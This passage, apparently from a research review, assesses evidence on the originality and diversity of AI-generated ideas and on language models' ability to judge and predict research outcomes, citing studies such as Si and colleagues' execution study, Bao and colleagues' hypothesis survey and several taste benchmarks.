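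In another version of the task, participants had to borrow a property from an unrelated source, such as an octopus or a tornado. People averaged 2.93, OpenAI's o3 averaged 3.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.76. Both 2025 models also scored significantly higher than GPT-4o. This is some evidence of progress, although the difference was not significant in the version about unmet needs.

The two product experiments can't be read as a trend from 2023 to 2025 because the human ideas came from students on an innovation course in the first and from ordinary online participants in the second. Both experiments relied on raters' impressions, which cannot show whether a product already exists. With the borrowed sources, the most original tenth of human ideas were as original as the models' top tenth, but raters found them much less useful. For example, one person who took inspiration from a pickle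 proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and leaks juice.

### Why good ideas can resemble each other

Diversity, unlike novelty, compares the ideas in a set with each other. Suppose a thousand people each ask a model for one new product idea, and 400 of them receive the same clever suggestion. Each of the 400 may rightly consider it novel, but the thousand answers contain at most 601 different ideas. Gupta and Pruthi found this homogenisation in the titles of AI-written research proposals.

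Terwiesch and colleagues also found that GPT-4's product ideas were less diverse than students' ideas. The average similarity between two of GPT-4's ideas was 0.41, compared with 0.22 for two of the students' ideas. They reanalysed data from three earlier studies and again found that machine ideas were less diverse. When GPT-4o produced only one idea per session, diversity fell sharply, probably because the model no longer had its earlier ideas in context and so couldn't avoid repeating them. The same limitation applies when different users ask for ideas in separate sessions.

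Post-training to match human preferences may be part of the reason models give a narrow range of answers. For example, a model might compare time to a river in 40% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a glacier in 30%. If raters like the river best and training makes it four times as likely relative to each of the others, its share rises to 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 73%. The average answer may be better, but the answers are less varied.

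Reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, could add to this effect. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Training on such scores could push models towards a single idea of a good answer.

There is still little evidence for this explanation. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, but Padmakumar and colleagues found more original wording after post-training in the one pair of models they compared.

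### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang and colleagues also found strong similarities between models from different companies. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. Average embedding similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that companies may share sources of training data or train on text generated by other models.

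In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these figures need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that same-request pairs with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The effect is therefore real but much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

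The critics' own data still show that models' answers are heavily concentrated. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team has a reliable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

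The product experiment does have a human comparison, and its results suggest that models from different companies have partly different ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas. Students scored 0.773 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.585. Several later models scored higher, including DeepSeek R1 from January 2025 at 0.752, but o3-mini from the same month scored only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers. A pool of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' score. To produce that score, two ideas from different companies' models must on average differ about as much as two students' ideas.

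Carichon and colleagues, by contrast, found that models from different providers converged on design problems. The choice of task probably matters, since there are more possible products for students than familiar metaphors for time. Even with this convergence, the models remain distinguishable. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading models can often name the company whose model wrote a story or article, although they have more trouble with text from open-weight models.

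### What prompting and analogy change

Better prompts recover some of the lost variety. Terwiesch and colleagues got more diverse ideas from GPT-4o by assigning it different personas or adding design constraints, such as a product that folds flat into an envelope. Including a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt helped much less. Carichon and colleagues found that simple instructions to think beyond the obvious increased novelty more than elaborate creativity methods designed for people.

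More varied wording doesn't always mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked the model to write as a startling poet, or to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant.

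Borrowing from another field helps people more reliably than it helps models. In the product experiment by Liu and colleagues, almost any unrelated source made human ideas more original, but the models gained nothing on average. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 benefited only when the source was far from the product in meaning. In the more distant half of the pairings, their ideas' originality rose by 0.12 points on the five-point scale, and in the most distant tenth it rose by 0.24. Liu and colleagues suggest that models already reach fairly remote associations without help, so a nearby source adds little.

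People and models also used the sources differently. Given a pickle as inspiration for a car, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. One of the researchers scored all 1,400 such ideas by hand, and the models' ideas more often borrowed how the source works than how it looks. So models can do more than join two words when they combine ideas, though an engineer may still need to check whether the result would work.

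## Machine research ideas judged by scientists and set against the literature

Research ideas, unlike stories or products, need specialists to judge them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large blind comparison of human and AI proposals. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with text) rated the proposals without knowing which were which. All the proposals concerned ways of prompting language models, across seven topics, including bias, coding and factual accuracy.

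The study compared three sets of 49 research proposals. Human experts wrote the first set, one proposal each. A system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the second and ranked its own ideas automatically. The third contained AI ideas re-ranked by a person. The team put every proposal into the same style so that reviewers could not identify its source from the writing. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the automatically ranked AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas may have been slightly less feasible, but there were too few reviews to be sure.

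For each topic, the system generated 4,000 ideas and removed the duplicates, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*. Zhang and colleagues point out that the study therefore compares one idea per person with machine ideas selected from a large batch. Such selection is a reasonable way to use a machine, but the score of 5.64 describes the whole procedure, not the model's typical idea. Some of the disguised copies that Gupta and Pruthi found came from the same generator, so part of the 0.8-point lead may reflect unfamiliar wording.

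### The same ideas after three months of work

Because a proposal can sound original and still lead nowhere, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Twenty-four ideas came from the AI system and 19 from human experts. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning its source. Because people carried out all the ideas, the study tests the ideas separately from AI agents' ability to run experiments.

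The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Each handed in code and a four-page paper, and 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews. The table shows the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, for the same 43 ideas as proposals and then as finished projects.

| Measure | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
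|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and by 0.63 for human ones (calculated before rounding). The large drop in effectiveness is easy to understand, because reviewers can see a finished project's results but have to guess from a proposal whether its method will work. The drop in novelty, which in this sample affected only the AI ideas, is more surprising because the methods had stayed the same. A novelty rating must therefore depend partly on how much detail the reviewer sees.

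On most measures, an idea's scores as a proposal correlated only weakly with its scores after execution. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the AI proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to become the less exciting projects.

After execution, the human ideas averaged higher on every measure, but whether this lead is statistically significant depends on what counts as one observation. When Si and colleagues treated each of the 181 reviews as a separate observation, the lead was significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score (p = 0.01 for each), though not for novelty. No difference was significant after they averaged the reviews of each project, which left 43 observations (p = 0.175 for the overall score).

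The first calculation assumes that the reviews are independent, but four or five of them concern the same project. If an experiment fails, all its reviewers will probably mark it down, so the extra reviews add little information about other ideas the same source might produce. The 181 reviews would contain no more information than 43 if reviewers of the same project always agreed, and would all count in full if those reviewers agreed no more often than reviewers of different projects. The actual amount of information is between these limits, but the per-idea calculation is safer because Si and colleagues wanted to draw a conclusion about ideas and assigned ideas at random.

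The tests also differed in that the per-review test was one-sided, checking only for a human lead, while the per-idea test checked for a lead in either direction. A one-sided test would roughly halve the per-idea p-value to 0.09, which is still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The evidence that AI ideas fell further than human ones is much stronger, even with 43 observations. Ideas vary widely in quality, which hides a modest difference between two group averages. Subtracting each idea's earlier score from its later one removes much of that variation. The AI ideas' larger drop was significant on all four measures, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their initial advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

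The difference in time spent on AI and human ideas is unlikely to explain the result. Researchers spent 94 hours carrying out AI ideas and 113 hours on human ones, but reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for faithfulness to the original idea. Dropouts are unlikely to explain the result either. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish, but only one stopped because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out.

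A smaller test supports the warning about judging ideas from text. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites. A blind judgement based only on the final text favoured the rewrite in ten of the pairs, and access to a literature search did not prevent this. Nobody tried the rewrites, so some might have worked better. But the researchers had revised their own versions in response to experiments and papers, and a reader of the final text cannot see that history.

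### Hypotheses about a scientist's own paper

Both studies by Si and colleagues covered one narrow field and one generator. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, covered biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and used many more judges. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from after 2023. Of these, 68% were in biology and 20% in medicine. The team left out the main repository for physics and computer science, partly because standard training datasets already include its papers in full.

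OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the puzzle, the factual background, and the authors' hypotheses from each paper. In the team's example, the background is that some lenders hold a whole group of borrowers responsible for each member's loan. The puzzle is why these borrowers repay more reliably than similar people with individual loans. The human hypothesis is that members watch each other and put pressure on anyone who might default.

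Each of 26 language models had to propose hypotheses from the background and the puzzle alone. To keep the authors' hypotheses out of the prompt, software discarded any background or puzzle with a sentence too similar to them. The team set the similarity threshold using 20,000 deliberate paraphrases, and the software caught 95% of them.

Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Five (o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1) were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The other two were "deep research" agents that also search the web. The newest models date from 2025, so the study covers older models than its publication date suggests.

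The team invited 112,101 authors, and 6,749 took part. A comprehension test and checks for careless answers left 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 authors. Each author saw five AI hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper, at least two from reasoning models (including the web-searching agents) and at least two from chat models. Software chose the five to be as different as possible. The authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and then said how likely they would be to study it.

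### Failing to diverge and to negate

In the study's title, "diverge" refers to the range of hypotheses that models propose for the same puzzle. Bao and colleagues measured this range with embeddings and found that the chat models' hypotheses were closer to each other than those of any other group. The reasoning models' hypotheses differed more from each other, from the chat models' and from the human authors'. Model size alone did not explain these differences.

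The title's claim about divergence is broader than this result. It fits the chat models, but Bao and colleagues could not draw a robust conclusion about whether reasoning models cover a wider or narrower range than people. Embeddings also don't measure whether a distant hypothesis is worth testing.

"Negating" means proposing a null hypothesis, a claim that two things are unrelated or that a treatment makes no difference. For the lending puzzle, a null hypothesis might be that peer pressure has no effect on repayment. Such claims matter because they rule out explanations that other researchers take for granted. People rarely proposed them, and all 26 models did so even less often. Web search did not solve the problem.

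Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this habit from the published record. Scientists tend not to publish failed experiments, so the record contains far more about effects that exist than about effects that don't. This is plausible, but the study's design allows another explanation. The prompt asked for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible". Since journals prefer positive results, the word "publishable" may have steered the models away from null hypotheses. The human hypotheses came from finished papers whose authors already knew their results, and some authors may have written a null hypothesis to fit a null finding. A fairer test would give people and models the same puzzle and the same instructions before any data existed.

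The null-hypothesis detector was 99.5% accurate on examples that o3-mini wrote, but these often contain obvious phrases such as "no effect". It may miss more null hypotheses when scientists or models express them indirectly.

Bao and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of papers whose abstracts contained no null claim had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where researchers use more AI. Bao and colleagues attribute the rise to language models. The timing fits, but other things also changed in those years, and two fields are too few to show that more AI use leads to fewer null claims.

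They also built a simulation in which AI speeds up studies but gives them shared errors and suppresses more null results. When research was fully automated, the simulated field's knowledge score was 0.47, compared with 0.76 when no null results were suppressed. They chose the suppression rates themselves (90% for human research and 98% for AI), so the simulation shows what could follow from such a difference and does not measure any real field.

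### What the authors' ratings mean

The scientists surveyed rated only AI hypotheses, so the survey, unlike the 2024 study, can't show whether scientists find AI ideas more or less original than human ones. Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field. Social scientists gave lower ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability than scientists in any other field. Bao and colleagues think models do worst where experts disagree about the right interpretation.

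Authors know their own paper's puzzle better than almost anyone, so they are well qualified to spot a hypothesis that is impossible or already known. But they have also spent months on an answer of their own. When a hypothesis was 0.1 more similar to the author's own on the embedding scale, the author rated it about 0.3 points less novel and about 0.3 points more likely to be true. Authors were also more willing to study such hypotheses, even after the analysis controlled for their other ratings.

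Scientists may favour their own ideas out of vanity or habit. They may also have chosen those ideas because the evidence supports them, in which case a hypothesis close to theirs is more likely to be true. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody tested the AI hypotheses.

The instructions defined novelty as going beyond the supplied background, so a hypothesis well known in the field but missing from that background could count as new unless the author marked it down anyway. The ratings are therefore closer to Boden's P-creativity (newness to a particular person) than to historical novelty.

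*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024) describes a study with a similar difficulty, in which 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found 4,451 AI-generated ideas. Each idea was for a possible collaboration between the rater and another group leader. The raters were again experts on the subject, but they may have reacted to the proposed partner or the fit with their own plans as well as to the idea.

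When deciding what to study, Bao's participants gave most weight to whether a hypothesis was likely to be true. Each extra point a hypothesis received for probability was associated with 0.31 extra points of willingness to study it, compared with 0.12 for novelty and 0.13 for feasibility. This preference was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments can be expensive. A survey that asked only which ideas scientists would adopt would therefore favour safe ideas over original ones.

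Highly cited scientists were somewhat less willing to study AI hypotheses, especially in the social sciences. They did not rate the hypotheses as lower in quality, so their reluctance seems to have another cause.

Only 6% of the invited authors took part. Bao and colleagues found that those who answered and those who didn't had no systematic differences in career length, publications, citations or earlier use of AI. The participants' specialities closely matched those of the whole collection (a correlation of 0.98), and giving extra weight to the kinds of scientist who rarely replied hardly changed the results.

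These checks cover only what the team could observe, which did not include attitudes to AI. Some scientists answered the invitation with abuse and others with praise. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that they reached a wide range of opinion, but it doesn't show that enthusiasts and sceptics completed the survey in proportion to their numbers among scientists. If either group was overrepresented, the average ratings could easily be too high or too low. This would matter less for comparisons between hypotheses that the same person rated, and would not affect the results on divergence and null hypotheses, which software calculated without using the ratings.

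The ratings can also be used to test automatic measures of novelty. Bao and colleagues took pairs of hypotheses to which the same scientist had given different novelty scores and tested whether each measure could pick the one rated more novel. New word sequences, embedding distance and several other measures did about as well as chance. These measures compared each hypothesis only with the supplied background, so checkers that search the whole literature might do better. Still, a higher score on such measures for a newer model would be weak evidence that scientists would find its ideas more original.

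### How far AI ideas range

Ratings of single ideas also don't show what happens when many scientists use the same tools. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* reported that its system's ideas lacked diversity when generated in large numbers. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, examined diversity on a much larger scale, with 219,655 AI-generated ideas from 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment, offshore wind power and heavy-ion physics.

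They gave each agent five related papers from 2020 to 2025 and asked for a new research question and method. The agents used five language models and five frameworks, which are programs that organise how a model develops an idea. The simplest framework prompted the model once for an idea. The other four had the model criticise and revise its ideas, had several agents discuss them, or ran tournaments between competing hypotheses. These four could also search for more papers, but only those available when the five starting papers appeared.

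Tang and Yang measured the spread of ideas within a research area by the average embedding distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between pairs. The average was 0.554 for AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. AI ideas were less spread out in all of the 12 broad fields except mathematics.

It is hard to tell from an average distance how serious such a narrowing is. Normalised entropy, another measure of diversity, makes uneven coverage easier to see. It requires sorting the ideas into k topics and working out the share p of ideas in each one:

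normalised entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all topics) / log k

Normalised entropy is 1 when every topic has the same share of ideas and 0 when all the ideas fall into one topic. If 100 ideas are split evenly among four topics, with 25 in each, it is 1. If 70 fall into one topic and 10 into each of the others, the sum is 1.36 in base-2 logarithms, and dividing by log 4, which is 2, gives 0.68.

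If two ideas on the same topic are 0.4 apart and two ideas on different topics are 0.6 apart, the average distance is 0.55 for the even set and 0.50 for the lopsided one. That is a drop of only about 10%, even though one topic takes up 70% of the ideas in the lopsided set. A 7.5% drop could therefore result from a strong preference for a few topics.

The similarity among the AI ideas could also mean very little. They all followed a few set formats, which alone can make embeddings more similar, while the human papers had many authors and reported finished work. Sorting the ideas by topic would help show which explanation is right, although the result would depend on how broad the topics were.

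Tang and Yang also measured how far the ideas were from their starting papers. The average distance was 0.322 for AI ideas, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the same five papers. The AI ideas stayed closer even though every framework's instructions encouraged new directions beyond the starting papers. This gap is larger than the gap in spread, but the comparison is less fair, because a paper may cite another only for a statistical method or in a passing remark and be about something else. A better comparison would use ideas that scientists proposed from the same five papers.

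The third measure was the share of the next year's most common keywords that appeared among the ideas. AI ideas covered 28.5% and the later human papers covered 36.5%. As with Jiang's matches to later papers, a low score does not necessarily mean the ideas lacked originality, because they could have been ahead of their time. But these ideas also stayed close to their starting papers, which makes that less likely. Some of the models may have been trained on the later papers, but that should have raised their scores, so it does not explain the shortfall.

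### Comparing older and newer models

The 2024 novelty score and the 2026 ratings can't be used to show a trend, because they were collected in very different ways. The reviewers in 2024 read full proposals about prompting, rated them from 1 to 10 and compared them with human proposals. Bao's participants read hypotheses of one to three sentences about their own papers and rated them from 1 to 9, with no human ideas among them. Any change in the average could come from differences in the scale, the field, the prompt, the selection of ideas or the judges.

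Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Bao and colleagues grouped their models by type, not release date, and found that the reasoning models proposed a wider range of hypotheses. But model type doesn't correspond closely to release date. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which counts as a chat model in this study, and o3, a reasoning model, within days of each other in April 2025. The wider range also doesn't show that the hypotheses were better or more original.

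Tang and Yang gave several models the same kind of task. The table lists them roughly from least to most capable, with the figure for human papers after each AI figure.

| Model | Spread within a research area (AI / human) | Distance from starting papers (AI / human) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.545 / 0.599 | 0.337 / 0.410 |
| Hermes-4-14B | 0.553 / 0.599 | 0.318 / 0.410 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.562 / 0.599 | 0.314 / 0.410 |
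| Qwen3-35B-A3B | 0.572 / 0.599 | 0.319 / 0.410 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.518 / 0.585 | 0.289 / 0.411 |

Among the four open-weight models, spread rose with size. But GPT-5.4, by far the most capable of the five, had the narrowest spread and stayed closest to its starting papers, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, moved furthest from them. GPT-5.4 should have led on both measures if capable models were becoming more adventurous by default. But a weak model may drift from its sources because it misunderstands them, so distance is not always a sign of originality, and five models from different companies are too few to establish a trend.

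The framework affected how far ideas were from the starting papers more than the model did. Average distance ranged from 0.265 with a single request to 0.382 with Agent Laboratory, whose instructions call for ideas "unlike anything seen before". The range between models was less than half as wide. An apparent improvement from one year's AI scientist to the next could therefore come entirely from new instructions. Although Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from the starting papers, they were also the least varied within each research area.

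A proper test of change over time would give old and new models the same starting papers, prompts and number of attempts. The same reviewers would rate all the ideas in one blind batch, together with new human ideas, and researchers would carry out a random sample of them. The last step is expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, 43 projects and 181 reviews cost roughly $120,000 in fees, excluding computing, and each researcher had three months to finish. Companies can release several new models in the time it takes to recruit researchers, run the projects and review the results.

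Scientists may also have used language models to develop or write up some of the human ideas in these comparisons. Bao and colleagues took their human hypotheses from preprints posted after 2023, when many scientists had access to language models, and some of the papers that Tang and Yang used are just as recent. If the gap between human and AI ideas narrows in future studies, it could be because models have become more original or because scientists' own ideas increasingly start with a model.

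## Tests of whether models can tell good research from bad

A generator that produces thousands of ideas per topic, like the one Si and colleagues built, is useful only if someone can pick out the few worth pursuing. Models are unreliable judges of novelty, but an idea can be good without being new, so other tests ask models to compare proposals, rank papers or predict results without running experiments. The right answer in these tests may be an expert's preference, a paper's later citations or the outcome of an experiment.

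### Agreement with experts

The TASTE benchmark, by Baig and colleagues, uses expert preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

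Before the discussions, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Transcripts show that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighting importance, tractability and novelty differently.

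The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of expert accuracy. Nineteen models released between late 2025 and summer 2026 scored from about 41% to 60%. Newer models were not clearly more accurate. Only the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored higher than guessing would usually produce, and only narrowly. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do that well nearly 40% of the time. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is harder to explain by luck.

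Some of the models' errors look correctable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question.

The benchmark may also be unusually hard for models, because it includes only proposals that Opus 4.6 graded highly. This filter probably removed many proposals with weaknesses that a model can detect. Models might do better on human proposals of more varied quality.

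### Predicting citations

Citations reflect the choices of many more researchers than a panel can include. *TastyBench* uses 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Its creators counted each paper's citations over 15 months and fitted a straight line:

C(t) = a + bt

One test compared models' choices between research projects with the papers' citation velocity, which is the slope of a paper's total citations over time, measured in months. A model read short descriptions of two papers' methods, without the results, and recommended one project. The test combined many such choices into a ranking and compared it with the ranking by citation velocity. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, even when the prompt asked directly which paper had the higher velocity.

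The test's creators concluded that models do not have superhuman research taste. But no people took the test, so the models' low scores don't show whether researchers would do better or worse. The creators also suspect that citation velocity partly measures an author's prestige or access to computing power.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, report much higher scores. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained models to pick the paper in each pair with significantly more citations. They then tested the models on 1,000 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. A model had to be right both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

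Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. On papers from 2025, the Qwen model improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. The improvement remained when Tong and colleagues used only papers that appeared after the original model's release, so it cannot simply be the result of memorizing which papers became popular.

These models had an important advantage over those in *TastyBench* because they read titles and abstracts, and an abstract usually includes the results. They were therefore predicting how other researchers would receive finished work. Choosing a project is harder because nobody yet knows whether the method works.

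Popularity is also an imperfect measure of merit. Besides citations, the trained Qwen model could predict peer-review scores (88.5%) and online attention (86.3%). Tong and colleagues take this as evidence of general scientific judgement, but a model that had learned which claims attract attention could get the same results. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points when the two papers being compared had links to the same academic or covered similar topics. The model has therefore learned more than which authors and subjects are fashionable, but it could still favour a paper whose claim is appealing but wrong.

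Tong and colleagues also used a smaller trained judge to reward a model for the ideas it proposed. Three other language models preferred the model's ideas after this training to its ideas before it in 81.5% of comparisons. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Si and colleagues had found that AI proposals can lose their apparent advantage once researchers try them.

### Predicting which method will win

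Experimental results are a less subjective standard. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training. The models had to predict which method had done better on most of the benchmarks in a published comparison.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search papers published before June 2024, when its training data ended. Every published test pair included at least one idea from after that date. The table shows the results.

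| Test | Pairs | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas from several areas of AI | 1,585 | 77% | About 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning |
| Published ideas on five NLP topics | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | None |

Wen and colleagues describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing. But they too marked an answer wrong if it changed when the order of the two options was swapped, and random guessing would score only 25% under that rule. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had some skill before fine-tuning, hidden by inconsistent answers.

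The comparison with experts covered only 45 pairs. The system was right on 29, the experts' majority vote on 22, and the most accurate expert for each topic on a combined 27. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each judgement, far less than a researcher would before committing months to a project.

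The 33 unpublished pairs came from the projects in Si and colleagues' execution study, so the model could not have read the results. These pairs therefore guard best against leaked answers, but guessing would score at least as high about 8% of the time. Each pair also compared a new idea with an established baseline, so if most of the new ideas failed, a judge that always chose the baseline would score above 50% without evaluating any of them.

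Wen and colleagues tested 289 possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more mathematical method. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser, so shortcuts seem to account for some but not all of its success. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning as well as the outcomes lowered its accuracy slightly, to about 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that much of the reasoning was unsound.

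A much smaller model can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But the main test set covered the same years as the training set, so some of the test papers may have been in Qwen3-8B's pretraining data. They also tested it on papers published since 2024 in other fields and report that the skill transferred. Qwen3-8B came out in 2025, so its pretraining data may have included some of those papers too.

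*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses over 2,600 experiment records from nine AI research settings. Giving models knowledge from past experiments improved their ranking of untried changes in the same setting by 0.27 in Spearman correlation, and could help more than switching models or reasoning for longer. Over several rounds with a fixed number of experiments, this knowledge increased the best gain achieved by 15.8%.

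AI companies may be able to improve their models' judgement this way by training them on private experiment logs. But such logs are expensive to create from scratch. The 2,600 records represent more than 171,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Newer models also predict experiment scores somewhat better than older ones when both can see earlier experiments and scores from the same run. In *TasteVal*, which gives models this information, a scaled measure of prediction error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo.

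### Knowing what can be predicted

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) describes models that beat specialists in an early test of predicting results outside AI research. Wen and colleagues point out that the models only had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. Even a small fine-tuned model could do this more than 80% of the time.

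*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, answered between 14% and 26% correctly, while experts in the relevant subfields averaged about 20%. Two-fifths of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing at random on those alone would score roughly 10% to 13% overall.

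The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without an experiment and about 80% on those they considered very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever feasibility rating they gave. A laboratory can save money by skipping expensive experiments whose results it can reliably predict, but the models don't help it choose which to skip, because their ratings don't indicate which predictions are likely to be right.

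Models also did better on the questions that experts considered predictable, but failed to recognise that these questions were easier. They were poor at choosing relevant background knowledge as well. Facts selected by experts raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, while facts the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

Sehwag and colleagues tried to limit leakage by turning off web search and using only papers published after March 2025. The newest models may still have been trained on some of these papers, but that would have raised their scores, so it cannot explain the low scores.

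### The next step in a real research session

Researchers make many smaller decisions after choosing a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of these decisions. The test used sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing.

Anthropic selected 129 moments in research sessions when the researcher's next step sent the session off course. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated the step from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

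The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* gives 60% for Mythos and 50% for Opus 4.7, but the figure for Opus 4.7 was about 59%. Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the human researcher had gone wrong, so a result of 50% wouldn't support the post's conclusion that a human researcher's taste is no longer better than the AI's. A second researcher might also beat the first one's choice at those moments more than half the time.

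Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a fifth of the decisions in a session were detours and the rest were strong steps, the models' overall win rate would be about 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%, or 29%. The real mixture is unknown, and many decisions are probably neither very good nor very bad.

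Hindsight also favours the model, because the judge could see where the researcher's detour led but couldn't see any problems the model's suggestion would have caused, since nobody carried it out. The judge may also prefer suggestions that resemble its own.

These biases affect the comparison between models less, because all the models were tested on the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is about twice the sampling error expected if the two results were independent, so it is reasonable evidence that newer models suggest better next steps, or at least steps that Claude rates higher. Anthropic calls it an early signal and considers people to still have the advantage in research taste.

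### From two options to an open field

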